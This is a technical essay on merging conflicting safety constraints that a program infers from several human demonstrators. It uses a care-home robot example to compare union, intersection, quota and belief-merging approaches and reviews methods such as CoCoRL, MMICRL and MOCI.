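# Merging Conflicting Constraints Learned from Many People into One Agent's Constraints

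## The problem and a worked case

Constraint learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a program observes people doing a task and infers which limits on behaviour they were respecting. An artificial agent, such as a robot, can then keep to the same limits, including in tasks that nobody has demonstrated. This is useful because people find many limits hard to write down. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The robot's owner may forget to mention this limit because a human helper would not need to be told.

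The inference usually works from opportunities that the person passed up. Suppose the program already knows the task and has a measure of how well any behaviour performs it (a reward). If the person avoided an open route that would have scored better, something on that route was probably off limits. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) introduced an early algorithm based on this reasoning, and *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) added a way to rank candidate constraints by how well each explains the behaviour. Usually, more than one constraint fits the evidence. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three different forbidden regions that explain the same path equally well. It also notes that forbidding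 whatever the person did not do is a trivial solution that fits any demonstration.

All of this gets harder when the program learns from several people. Most researchers who use more than one demonstrator (a person whose behaviour serves as evidence of what an agent may do) assume that everyone obeys the same limits and differs only in their goals. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who share a speed limit but differ in how aggressively they drive and whether they take the short road or the scenic one. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), which works from users' preferences, likewise assumes that all users agree about safety. Under that assumption, extra people only help, because anything one of them does must be allowed, so each new person can only reduce what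 might be forbidden.

Without that assumption, extra people have the opposite effect. If everyone has their own limits, an agent that tries to respect them all must avoid whatever anyone rules out, and each new person can only add to that list. Liu and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and describe a 2023 method by Qiao and colleagues that sorts recorded behaviour by type of person and learns one constraint for each type. The method does not combine these constraints, which is fine for an agent that always knows whose rules apply. But a robot working for several people at once has to act under a single set of limits, so someone has to decide how to combine theirs.

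### Three people and a care-home robot

A robot in a care home brings evening medication to a resident's room. Three yes/no features describe whether it enters the room (*a*), records video (*b*), and reports a refused dose to the staff (*c*). A *plan* is one complete way for the agent to behave, written here as three digits in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, so 100 means entering, not recording and not reporting. The robot can record from the doorway without entering, so all 2³ = 8 combinations are possible plans.

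Ana, Ben and Chloe have each shown the robot how they want the round done. An inference method has derived an *acceptable set* for each person from what they did and avoided. This set contains the plans that the evidence suggests the person would accept.

| Plan | What the robot does | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | stays out, no video, no report | accepts | – | – |
| 001 | stays out, no video, reports | accepts | – | accepts |
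| 010 | stays out, films, no report | – | – | – |
| 011 | stays out, films, reports | – | – | accepts |
| 100 | enters, no video, no report | – | accepts | – |
| 101 | enters, no video, reports | – | – | – |
| 110 | enters, films, no report | – | accepts | – |
| 111 | enters, films, reports | – | – | – |

Ana accepts only outcomes with no entry and no recording, and leaves reporting open. Ben accepts only entry without a report, and Chloe accepts only a report without entry. Both leave recording open. A person's *base* is their acceptable set written as a logical formula. Ana's is ¬*a* ∧ ¬*b* ("not *a* and not *b*"), Ben's is *a* ∧ ¬*c* and Chloe's is ¬*a* ∧ *c*.

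These three formulas come from *On Consensus in Belief Merging* (Schwind and Marquis, 2018), but the care home setting is invented. In the original, three American travellers disagree about whether a Paris railway station is in the south of the city, whether it is in the east, and whether they can reach it from the airport in under half an hour. The logic is identical, but the travellers can consult a map and find that at least one of them was wrong. There is no equivalent reference for deciding whether a robot may enter a bedroom.

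The formal theory allows both readings. In *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2011) treat a base as a division of all possibilities into those a person finds acceptable and those the person does not. A possibility is acceptable as a belief if there is enough evidence for it, and as a goal if the person desires it enough. Constraints are closer to goals, but the fit is imperfect because people tolerate many things they do not desire. Everaere and colleagues concede that a two-way split only approximates a fuller ranking. For example, Ana may mind the camera far more than the visit, but her set of acceptable possibilities cannot show that difference.

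The *profile* is the collection of all the demonstrators' acceptable sets. It keeps duplicates, so if a night nurse had the same set as Ana, that set would appear twice. A merging rule can therefore take into account how many people share a set. The profile does not record names or order, so swapping Ana's set with Ben's leaves it unchanged.

The robot's designers could pool the recordings, on the usual assumption that everyone respects the same limits. Scobee and Sastry's method learns a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so a single recording of Ben walking into the room removes "do not enter" from the candidate constraints. If each person had demonstrated every plan they accept, pooling would leave five of the eight plans looking safe. Ana and Chloe both reject one of these five, 110, in which the robot walks in filming and reports nothing, but the pooled data would not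 show that people disagree.

### Contradiction and near-emptiness

No plan in the table is acceptable to all three people, a situation called *contradiction*. Ana and Chloe accept only plans that keep the robot out, Ben accepts only plans that bring it in, and every plan does one or the other. Ben and Chloe also conflict over reporting. Neither of them conflicts with Ana over video, because each accepts at least one plan with the camera off. So there seems to be no reason to drop her objection to filming along with the other constraints.

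Without Ben, the constraints no longer contradict each other. Plan 001 is the only one of the eight that both Ana and Chloe accept. In it, the robot stays outside, films nothing and reports a refused dose. This is *near-emptiness*, where the demonstrators' constraints are compatible but leave the agent almost nothing it may do.

Near-emptiness is easier to overlook than contradiction. A program searching for a plan that everyone accepts fails if the constraints contradict each other, and somebody notices. If only 001 is left, the program finds it and continues, with no alternative if the evening goes badly. One practical detail can then turn near-emptiness into contradiction. If the resident cannot get out of bed and the robot has to go in, 001 is useless, and no plan satisfies both Ana and Chloe, just as none satisfied all three people.

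The set of plans that everyone accepts can shrink quickly as people are added. If each person accepted a random half of the plans, independently of the others, three people would on average all accept one plan in eight, and ten people about one in a thousand (1/2¹⁰). Real people's limits overlap much more than that, but constraint learning tends to make the learned limits too strict. Shah and colleagues tested their method on a six-by-six grid with 20 simulated paths, half from a traveller who preferred grass and half from one who preferred rocks. Using all the paths together, it correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless tiles merely because neither traveller had gone there. Learning a separate constraint from each person's smaller share of the data would leave more tiles unvisited and probably produce more such mistakes, and an agent that respected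 every constraint would be bound by all of them. A nearly empty overlap may therefore be due more to a lack of data than to how strict people are.

There is no natural cut-off for "nearly", and counting plans doesn't provide one, because the count depends on how finely the designer describes behaviour. If the designer adds a fourth feature that nobody cares about, such as whether the robot plays a chime, Ana and Chloe share two plans of sixteen instead of one of eight, but they are no better off. The designer needs to know whether the surviving plans let the agent do its job tolerably well, and cannot work that out from the logic alone.

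These tools were developed for merging beliefs, where a narrow overlap is useful. If the accounts of two honest witnesses together leave only one possibility, the case is solved. Schwind and Marquis call it a fundamental expectation of belief merging that a group without conflicts should end up with beliefs at least as strong as those of its members. The standard requirements on merging rules include this expectation, as a later section shows. But stronger constraints leave an agent less freedom to act. Because belief merging treats Ana and Chloe's single plan as a success, it helps a good deal when constraints contradict each other but rather little when they leave almost no options.

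### What a merging rule takes in and gives back

An *integrity constraint* is a condition that every merged result must meet whatever the demonstrators say, such as a physical fact, a law or a requirement of the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives the example of a city council that can afford only some of its projects and cannot fit both a car park and a playground on one site. The care-home case has no integrity constraint unless stated otherwise, so all eight plans are open. If regulations required the home to report every refused dose, the four plans without a report would be ruled out. Those four include both of the plans Ben accepts, so he would have no acceptable plan left, whatever Ana and Chloe think.

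A *merging operator* is a rule that turns a profile and an integrity constraint into one merged set of plans. The agent then chooses a plan from this set, normally the one that does the task best. The simplest operator keeps only the plans everyone accepts, but for Ana, Ben and Chloe there are none. Any operator that returns a plan for them must therefore include one that somebody rejects.

### Plans or permissions

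So far, the designer has merged sets of whole plans. The designer could instead ask each person about each action, such as whether the robot may enter or whether it may film, and merge the answers. The first approach draws on belief merging, which grew out of attempts to combine databases and sensor readings that disagreed. The second draws on judgment aggregation, the theory of combining several people's yes/no judgments on logically connected questions. That theory grew out of a puzzle about courts, in which judges who each reason consistently can reach an inconsistent verdict by majority vote.

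To turn each person's acceptable set into yes-or-no answers, the designer must ask two questions about each of the three features, six in all. For example, Ana and Chloe both say the robot may report a refused dose, but Chloe insists on the report and Ana is indifferent. To tell them apart, the designer must also ask whether the robot may leave a refusal unreported, to which Ana says yes and Chloe says no. For these three people, the six answers are enough to reconstruct each acceptable set exactly, because each person fixes two features and leaves the third free.

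The six questions can miss a limit on a combination of actions. A fourth demonstrator, Dev, would be an example if he accepted the robot in the room and filming from the doorway, but not filming inside the room. His acceptable set contains six plans, all except 110 and 111. Yet he truthfully answers yes to all six questions, since each action and each omission appears in some plan he accepts, so anyone who rebuilt his limits from those answers would conclude that he has none.

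The designer can fix this by adding a question about filming inside the room, then more questions for other combinations. Covering every combination takes one question per plan, which means eight questions here and more than a million for an agent with twenty features. In *Propositional Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis describe judgment aggregation as working from partial information because a complete list of questions would be so long. To compare it fairly with belief merging, they use the list of all possibilities as the list of questions. With that list, every merging operator has a counterpart in judgment aggregation and vice versa, according to their *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation* (2017). With shorter lists, the two approaches can easily produce incompatible results, even when both rules meet reasonable conditions.

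Later results therefore depend on the choice of encoding, and a theorem about votes on separate permissions may not hold for sets of plans. The inference method may determine the encoding before anyone thinks about merging. Scobee and Sastry define a constraint as a list of forbidden pairs of state and action, which is easy to convert into questions about permission. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) constructs a safe set of whole policies (rules for what an agent does in each state) from mixtures of demonstrated behaviour, which is much closer to an acceptable set. Permissions are also easier to check and correct, since Ana could read six answers and fix a wrong one but could hardly do the same with a list of a million plans. However, they are a poor fit for anyone like Dev, whose limits concern combinations.

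## Inferring what each demonstrator accepts

So far, Ana, Ben and Chloe's acceptable sets have been given. In practice, a program has to infer them from recordings, usually by *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds limits that the behaviour must respect. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers those limits from recordings of someone who respected them.

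### From recordings to a constraint

Liu and colleagues explain the procedure with a walker on a grid. With no constraint, the program's best route runs straight to the goal. The demonstrator took a detour, so the program marks part of the straight route as forbidden and plans again. If the new route uses another shortcut that the demonstrator avoided, the program marks that too. It repeats these steps until its best route matches the demonstrator's.

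Kim and colleagues write this as a single optimisation problem:

max over *c* and λ, min over π, of: *J*(πᴰ, *r* − λ*c*) − *J*(π, *r* − λ*c*)

Here *r* is the reward for each action in each state, which is known. The program must infer *c*, the cost of each action in each state, from a set of candidates, and λ is the weight on that cost. The demonstrator's policy is πᴰ and the program's own is π. *J* is a policy's expected total, so *J*(π, *r* − λ*c*) is π's expected total reward minus λ times its expected total cost. The inner step chooses π to maximize this quantity for the current *c* and λ. The outer step chooses *c* and λ to make the demonstrator's total exceed π's by as much as possible, which means placing costs where π goes and the demonstrator does not.

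Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, this produces a policy that earns at least as much as the demonstrator and violates the true constraint at most slightly more than the demonstrator did. They do not guarantee that *c* is the true constraint, because we cannot tell from the recordings which of two constraints is right if they differ only in places the demonstrator never went. This ambiguity matters little for imitating one person, but it matters for merging, because a merging operator works on the whole of each acceptable set, including the parts that nobody demonstrated.

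The acceptable set contains the plans whose expected total cost under *c* is at most a threshold ε. Setting ε = 0 gives a hard limit, which suits the yes/no sets in the care-home table. A higher ε gives a soft limit, which allows occasional violations as long as the average cost stays low.

If an agent learns a constraint as a penalty subtracted from its reward, it will break the constraint whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty removes. Liu and colleagues imagine a demonstrator who always takes a route worth 9 points and never the shorter one worth 10. Either a ban on the shorter route or a 1.5-point penalty for taking it would explain this. If the longer route is worth only 8 points in a new setting, an agent with the ban still takes it, but an agent with the penalty takes the shorter route, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty.

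Most of these methods assume that the program knows the reward, because many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same behaviour. This assumption is reasonable for a robot crossing a grid but much less so for a carer, because the program must also infer part of what the carer considers a good evening round. A related approach is to keep every reward that fits the behaviour, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) does for experts of differing skill.

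### What an untaken action is worth

The inference relies on what people did not do, but an action can be missing from a recording for reasons unrelated to the demonstrator's limits. Chloe may keep the robot out of the bedroom because she cannot steer it around the bed. Ana's recordings may contain no report to the staff because nobody refused a dose while she was demonstrating. Someone who sees no use for the camera will leave it off even if they don't mind it.

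Scobee and Sastry's version of the method, which Liu and colleagues also set out, makes it possible to calculate how much each omission counts. It assumes that people choose behaviour with a probability that grows with its reward. If τ is one complete course of behaviour and *C* a set of bans, then

P(τ given *C*) = exp(*r*(τ)) / *Z*(*C*) if τ respects *C*, and 0 otherwise,

where *Z*(*C*) is the sum of exp(*r*) over everything that *C* allows. The recordings fix the numerator, so the only way to make them more probable is to shrink *Z*, by banning behaviour that pays well and that nobody showed. Each ban also carries a charge, so that the program adds only those that explain a good deal.

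Suppose that entering the room is worth 2 points because it makes the resident more likely to take the tablets, filming is worth 1, and reporting is worth nothing. On several evenings Ana shows plan 000, in which the robot stays out, films nothing and reports nothing. If all eight plans were open to her, the model would give that choice a probability of 1.6%. Banning entry raises the probability to 13%, banning filming as well raises it to 50%, and adding a ban on reporting raises it to 100%. The first two bans match Ana's real limits, but the third is spurious because she has no objection to reports.

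Measured in natural logarithms, which these methods usually use for their cut-off, the ban on entry gains 2.13 per recording, the ban on filming 1.31 and the ban on reporting 0.69. Shah and colleagues tried cut-offs of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 2. At 0.5 or below, all three of Ana's bans would pass, and at 2 only the ban on entry would. A cut-off of 1 gives the right answer here, but only someone who already knew Ana's limits could have chosen it for that reason. That cut-off also works only if the reward is right. If the designer had given filming no points, its ban would also gain 0.69, and no cut-off could separate it, a limit Ana really holds, from the ban on reporting, which appears only because nobody happened to refuse a dose. Recording more evenings of the same kind would not help.

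So an untaken action is good evidence of a limit only when the person had a clear reason to take it. Even then, the method assumes a fairly competent demonstrator. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the movements of a simulated four-legged robot and learned from those recordings, the program no longer recovered the exact constraint, although its policy still outperformed the noisy demonstrator and was just as safe. Noisy demonstrations can therefore still produce a safe robot, but they are less reliable for inferring what the demonstrator would accept.

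Some methods make the problem worse by judging a whole route at once, multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is safe. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, point out that a single unfamiliar step can then make an entire route seem unsafe, so the agent becomes very conservative. Even without such a step, a route of fifty steps that are each 95% likely to be safe is rated only 8% likely to be safe. The agent can also take too much risk, because a large enough reward can outweigh the danger of steps that are only about 50% likely to be safe. Papadopoulos and Vouros score each step separately and try to keep the value of an unfamiliar step below that of the nearest demonstrated one.

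Another response is to be strict on purpose. A 2024 method by Liu and colleagues returns a constraint at least as restrictive as the true one, at whatever confidence level the designer chooses. For a single demonstrator this is a sensible precaution, and the designer can also use the method to decide when to stop collecting recordings. With several demonstrators, whether the strictness is acceptable depends on how the program combines their constraints.

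### Union or intersection

Let *Dᵢ* be the set of plans that person *i* has demonstrated, and *Aᵢ* the set of plans that person accepts. We assume that nobody demonstrates a plan they would reject, so *Dᵢ* is a subset of *Aᵢ*.

If everyone has the same limits, there is only one acceptable set, and the program can treat the *union* of the demonstrated plans as safe. But if limits differ from person to person, a plan that suits everybody has to lie in the *intersection* of their acceptable sets.

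For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the union contains the five plans from the care-home example: 000, 001, 011, 100 and 110. Only Ben objects to 001, and two of the three people object to each of the other four, so the intersection is empty. An agent that could choose any plan in the union would pick the one with the highest score, which on the points above is 110, a plan only Ben accepts. In general, an agent that maximises reward over a union will tend to choose the most permissive person's plan, because extra permissions allow it to score higher.

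CoCoRL, the method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, takes the union idea further. It describes each demonstrated policy πᵢ by a list of averages, *f*(πᵢ), which records how much of each feature the policy is expected to produce over time. Its safe set contains every policy π whose averages are a blend of the demonstrated ones:

*f*(π) = λ₁*f*(π₁) + … + λₖ*f*(πₖ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₖ = 1

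The λs here are blending weights, not prices. The possible blends form the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Every policy in the hull is safe if the demonstrations are, because CoCoRL assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of the features. The cost of a blend is therefore the same weighted average of the demonstrators' costs, which is within the limit if all of those costs are. The hull is also the largest set that can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions, because for any policy outside it, some constraints fit all the demonstrations but rule that policy out. CoCoRL doesn't need to know what the demonstrators were trying to achieve, so it avoids the assumption about rewards that weakens the other methods.

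CoCoRL works well when its assumption holds. On 10 × 10 grids with random goals and restricted cells, it always returned safe policies, while methods that inferred only rewards broke the constraints. In a driving simulator, it learned from cars turning left and right at a junction and then had to drive straight on. It stayed safe but needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. When the safe set was small, the planner sometimes found no usable policy and defaulted to standing still before the junction.

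When demonstrators conflict, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result is worse than a plain union. Suppose CoCoRL uses the three care-home features and a policy mixes 001, which Ana and Chloe accept, with 110, which Ben accepts, in equal parts. On average the robot enters on half the evenings, films on half and reports on half. A robot that alternates between 010 and 101 has the same averages, so its policy is also in the safe set, even though nobody accepts 010 or 101 and all three people would reject the robot's behavior every evening.

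Intersection is vulnerable when data is limited, because each person's set is estimated only from that person's recordings. Deliberately strict estimates make this worse, because each demonstrator's set adds a safety margin and the agent has to respect all of them.

An experiment that Kim and colleagues ran for a different purpose shows how severe this can be. A simulated robot had to learn the walls of a maze from demonstrations of ten tasks, each ending at a different cell in the right-hand column. Kim and colleagues trained a separate constraint on each task, then forbade whatever any of the ten forbade, which amounts to intersecting ten acceptable sets. In their published map, this wrongly closes 33 of the 64 open cells, including all ten goals. Averaging the ten constraints still closes 16 open cells. Training one constraint on all ten tasks together recovers the walls almost exactly.

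The walls were the same for every task, so intersection was the wrong choice there. But the spurious walls arose because each constraint was learned from one narrow set of recordings. Constraints learned separately from ten people whose limits really differed would have the same problem, and training one constraint on all their recordings would no longer be a legitimate fix.

### Methods for mixed demonstrators

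Kim and colleagues' 2023 multi-task method solves the optimisation problem above for all tasks at once. Each task *k* has its own reward *rₖ*, policy πₖ and Lagrange multiplier λₖ, but all tasks share one *c*. The method also discards in advance any *c* under which some demonstrator would have incurred a positive cost. This is the union rule again, which assumes that the demonstrators' constraints do not conflict.

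Even shared constraints are hard to identify. Kim and colleagues show that identifying *c* exactly requires as many distinct demonstrated policies as there are state-action pairs, and that each policy must reach the constraint's limit. A grid of 100 cells with four moves per cell would need 400 policies. They consider this goal unrealistic and prove the weaker result that a constraint learned from enough tasks, drawn at random from some population, works well on average for new tasks from that population.

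*Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, also 2023) drops the assumption that demonstrators share the same limits. Its method, MMICRL, is given unlabelled recordings and the number of demonstrator types. It estimates how often each type visits each combination of state and action, then assigns every recording to the type that makes it most probable. Next, it learns a separate constraint and policy for each type, using an extra training term to keep the types' policies distinct, and repeats the cycle.

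To test MMICRL, they gave two types of simulated robot opposed limits on where the robots could go, so that one type ran forwards and the other backwards. They compared MMICRL with a method that fits one constraint to all the demonstrators. The table gives the share of runs in which each type's policy broke that type's limit.

| Robot | One constraint for everybody (type 1 / type 2) | MMICRL (type 1 / type 2) |
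|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100% / 50% | 0% / 0% |
| Ant | 0% / 67% | 0% / 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% / 100% | 55% / 28% |
| Walker | 100% / 100% | 31% / 25% |

MMICRL was clearly better, but it was far from reliable on the swimmer and the walker, and the margins of error are wide because each method had only three training runs. It also coped when the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% of the recordings in the first round. Under a single constraint, the ant fully respected one type's limits but broke the other's two times in three. On grid maps, too, the single-constraint methods recovered only one type's constraint. Fitting one constraint to people who disagree may therefore favour one side, without anyone having chosen it, rather than produce a compromise.

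MMICRL keeps conflicting constraints apart, which makes it the most useful of these methods as a first step towards merging. What it returns is not quite a profile, however. It finds types, not people, and a profile has to keep track of how many people share a set. Counting the recordings of each type is a poor substitute, since someone who made forty recordings would then outweigh someone who made four. In a care home, where the staff know who made which recording, it would be better to keep the names and skip the sorting. (Sorting by type also appears in research on the value systems of groups, where there may be too many people to treat one by one.)

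Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning From Diverse Experts*, try to bring demonstrators' rewards, rather than their constraints, into agreement. Their method, MOIQ, infers a reward for each expert, with one component for each criterion of good performance. It penalises differences between the experts' inferred rewards to encourage what the researchers call reward consensus. The experts can still weigh the criteria differently, and once the components agree, the method can handle weightings that no expert demonstrated. MOIQ performed competitively when labels for the experts' preferences were scarce or noisy, and came close to expert level when all the labels were available.

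This is a kind of merging, and it makes sense for drivers who disagree about speed and comfort, but it does not carry over to limits. A reward component can always be outweighed by enough of something else, as in the example of the two routes. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* also proves that even when two demonstrators share a constraint, there may be no single penalty that explains them both. And a term that penalises differences will shrink real disagreements along with estimation errors. If Ana forbids entry and Ben insists on it, the program should not infer a consensus from their behaviour.

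The most recent method is MOCI, which Shah and colleagues published in May 2026. It combines a shared set of hard constraints with individual preferences. The program first estimates how likely each recording is to come from each type of demonstrator. It then adjusts each type's preference weights and adds bans one at a time, each time choosing the one that makes all the recordings most probable. It considers banning only states that no demonstrator visited.

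On a 5 × 5 grid, MOCI's constraints had a mean squared error of 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that assume everyone has the same goals. If each cell counts as either right or wrong, that is less than one wrong cell in 25, against about six and nine. Most of this advantage must come from something other than modeling differences in people's tastes, because MOCI did almost as well without modeling them. Shah and colleagues ran MOCI 50 times with a single type of demonstrator and 50 times with the correct two. The error was 0.0267 with one type and 0.0233 with two, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs, and the share of forbidden cells it found rose only from 93.5% to 95.5%.

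MOCI assumes that the demonstrators' constraints don't conflict. Because Ben enters the room, it never treats a ban on entry as a candidate constraint. Instead, it represents Ana's consistent refusal to enter as a strong negative weight on entry in her preferences. In the output, the three people would therefore appear to agree about what is permitted and differ only in their preferences.

### Telling a limit from a taste

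The choice between union and intersection depends on whether Ana has a limit or a taste, and the recordings may not be enough to tell. Suppose the program knows that everyone has the same reward, with 2 points for entering and 1 for filming. If all five plans in the union were open to Ana, the model would give 000 a probability of 3%. If she had her own limits, the probability would be 50%. If she chose 000 on three evenings, the likelihood ratio would favour separate limits by more than 4,000 to one.

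If Ana instead has her own reward, which subtracts 3 points each for entering and filming, the probability of 000 with the same five plans open is 48%, practically the same as with separate limits. A somewhat stronger dislike would make the two probabilities equal. The evidence for individual limits is therefore overwhelming if the program can assume a common reward, but almost nil if rewards may differ. CoCoRL and MOCI both allow for individual rewards, so neither could detect from data like these that its assumption of shared constraints was false.

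Different recordings could help. People set aside a taste when enough is at stake, but not a limit, so the informative evenings are those on which Ana would have to give up something substantial to stay out of the room. A designer can vary the tasks to include such evenings, or ask her. But each person has to demonstrate a variety of tasks. Kim and colleagues could learn one constraint from ten tasks because the walls were the same in all of them. Ana, Ben and Chloe may have different limits, so the program may need ten tasks from each of them, thirty in all. If one of them demonstrates only a few, the program will again mistake what that person never tried for what that person forbids.

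## Finding the conflict and allowing for mistaken demonstrators

When no plan suits everybody, often only a few of the demonstrators are in conflict. A *minimal conflict* is a group of people who have no acceptable plan in common but would have one if any single member left. Ana, Ben and Chloe have two minimal conflicts, one between Ana and Ben and one between Ben and Chloe. To find one, a program can start with the whole group and take people out one at a time, putting a person back only if those remaining share a plan. This takes one check per person. Listing every minimal conflict can take far longer, since ten people can have as many as 252.

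Checking constraints only in pairs can miss conflicts. Suppose one carer wants the robot to enter, another wants it to film whenever it enters, and a third allows no filming. Any two of these constraints can be satisfied together, but all three cannot, so the minimal conflict contains all three.

A *minimal removal* is a set of people whose departure leaves the others with a plan in common, with nobody removed unnecessarily. It has to include at least one person from every minimal conflict. The care home has two minimal removals. Removing Ben alone leaves plan 001, and removing Ana and Chloe together leaves Ben's two plans. The relationship also holds in reverse, as *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization (extended algorithms and examples)* (2023) sets out for logical formulas, so a program can derive the minimal conflicts from a complete list of minimal removals.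 *Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* (2012) traces the result to Reiter's work on fault diagnosis, where a minimal removal is called a minimal diagnosis.

That name suits a machine with a broken component, but it can mislead us about Ben. He is the smallest removal only because two people disagree with him. If two more carers shared his acceptable set, the smallest removal would be Ana and Chloe, even though we would have learned nothing new about either of them. Whenever a group splits into two camps and everyone in one camp conflicts with everyone in the other, the smallest removal is the smaller camp. This is effectively a majority vote, and its result depends on whom the designer happened to record. Ben may be the only one of the three who looks after residents who cannot get out of bed.

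A less drastic approach is to remove individual limits rather than whole people. Ana, Ben and Chloe have two limits each. Ben's demand for entry conflicts with Ana's ban and with Chloe's, and his ban on reports conflicts with Chloe's demand for one. Resolving these conflicts takes at least two removals, and there are two ways to do it with exactly two. One drops both of Ben's limits and leaves 001. The other drops his demand for entry and Chloe's demand for a report, which leaves 000. There is no reason to give up Ana's objection to filming, as observed earlier, because it belongs to no minimal conflict and so no minimal removal drops it.

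### Errors, contexts and disagreements

A conflict may come from an error, a difference in circumstances, or a real disagreement about what the robot may do, and finding it does not show which.

Errors in the inference and errors in the behaviour tend to have opposite effects. If the program mistakes an omission for a ban, it makes the acceptable set too small and finds conflicts that do not exist. A demonstrator's slip makes the set too large. For example, if Ana once sent the robot into the room by accident, a method that learns only limits respected in every recording would miss her ban on entry, and therefore her conflict with Ben.

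A recording can show only that a plan is acceptable, so every contradiction depends on bans inferred from what people never did. Ana's and Ben's constraints conflict because she never brought the robot in and he never left it outside. The designer should therefore start by checking whether each person had a clear reason to do what they avoided, and whether each ban still appears when the program learns from a random half of the recordings. A ban that appears only with some selections of recordings is probably spurious.

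Circumstances may differ without anyone noticing. Perhaps all of Ana's residents can come to the door and none of Ben's can, and each would do as the other does if they swapped residents. The designer then has nothing to merge and only needs to add a feature, *d*, for whether the resident can get up. Ana's base becomes "if *d*, then neither enter nor film", Ben's becomes "if not *d*, then enter and do not report", and the two are compatible.

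This repair is easy to overuse. Once Ana's limits apply only to mobile residents, the program has no data on what she would accept for the others. Five yes/no circumstances give 32 contexts, so 40 recordings from one person average about one per context. With enough circumstances, no two recordings are comparable, so no conflict can appear even if people disagree.

| Cause | After more varied recordings | After Ana and Ben swap residents | Sensible response |
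|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The conflict fades | No regular pattern | Correct the acceptable set |
| Different contexts | The conflict fades only once the program sorts recordings by circumstance | Each acts as the other did | Add the circumstance to the description |
| Real disagreement | The conflict remains | Each keeps to their own way | Choose a merging rule |

Swapping residents is the most informative of these tests, because more recordings of Ben with the same residents would never show whether his behavior reflects his own limits or their needs. If a swap is impractical, the designer can show Ana one of Ben's evenings and ask what she would have done. Her answer also helps distinguish a mistake from a settled view. However, people may deliberately misreport their limits, as discussed in a later section.

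### How errors alone can empty the overlap

Suppose a plan is acceptable to all of 50 people, but the program has an independent 5% chance of wrongly leaving it out of each person's inferred set. The plan is in the intersection only if all 50 sets include it, and the probability of that is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With ten people the probability is 60%, and with twenty it is 36%.

If all 50 people accepted all eight care-home plans, and errors about different plans were also independent, the intersection would still be empty 53% of the time, and the designer would face a contradiction even though nobody disagreed.

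Statisticians have studied the same problem with confidence sets, which are ranges meant to contain an unknown quantity with a stated probability. Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, consider *K* sets that each miss the target with probability at most α. The intersection of these sets is only guaranteed to contain the target with probability at least 1 − *K*α, which is zero or less when α = 5% and there are twenty or more sets. A merged set that keeps every point contained in more than half of the sets misses the target with probability at most 2α, here 10%, however the errors depend on each other. This is because the share of sets that miss the target is at most α on average, and if it reached one half with probability above 2α, the average would be higher than α.

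More generally, a rule that keeps whatever appears in more than a share τ of the sets succeeds with probability at least 1 − α/(1 − τ). At τ = 80% and α = 5%, this bound is 75%. A *quota* is the share or number of people who must agree for a result to hold.

If errors are independent, Gasparin and Ramdas can use the binomial distribution to set a much stricter quota. For 50 people and a 5% error rate, their rule requires 45 acceptances. A plan that everyone really accepts then passes 96% of the time, compared with 8% when unanimity is required.

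Unfortunately, the rule treats a real objection the same way as a mistake. Under the same quota, a plan that only one of the 50 people truly rejects survives about nine times in ten. With five real objectors, it survives about one time in ten. So the quota handles random errors well and protects a minority of five, but it usually overrides a lone dissenter. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the dissenter objects to, which the calculation leaves out.

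The errors in the 50 sets are also unlikely to be independent, because the same program infers every set. If it overestimates how useful filming is, it may infer a ban from everyone's indifference to the camera. If the program made identical mistakes for everybody, a plan would survive the intersection 95% of the time and otherwise disappear from all 50 sets at once, so a quota could not bring it back. Shared errors therefore do less damage to the overlap on average, but they are harder to spot because the demonstrators appear to agree.

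### One right answer and several fallible sources

Some questions a robot must answer have a correct answer, such as whether it can pass the bed without catching the resident's oxygen tube. If the carers' behaviour implies different answers to such a question, at least one of them is wrong. This gives the robot a reason to follow the majority that doesn't apply to tastes and values.

The justification comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose each source is right with probability *p*, independently. A majority of three is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

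*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 70% this gives 34.3% + 44.1% = 78.4%, which is better than any one source. At *p* = 40% it gives 6.4% + 28.8% = 35.2%, which is worse. With eleven sources, the majority is right 92% of the time at *p* = 70% and 25% of the time at *p* = 40%. As the number of sources grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% for any *p* above one half and zero for any *p* below it.

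The bad case is realistic for inferred constraints. If the program treats most of the actions that are rarely needed as forbidden, it may wrongly infer from six carers in ten that reporting a refused dose is forbidden. Adding more carers then makes the wrong answer more certain.

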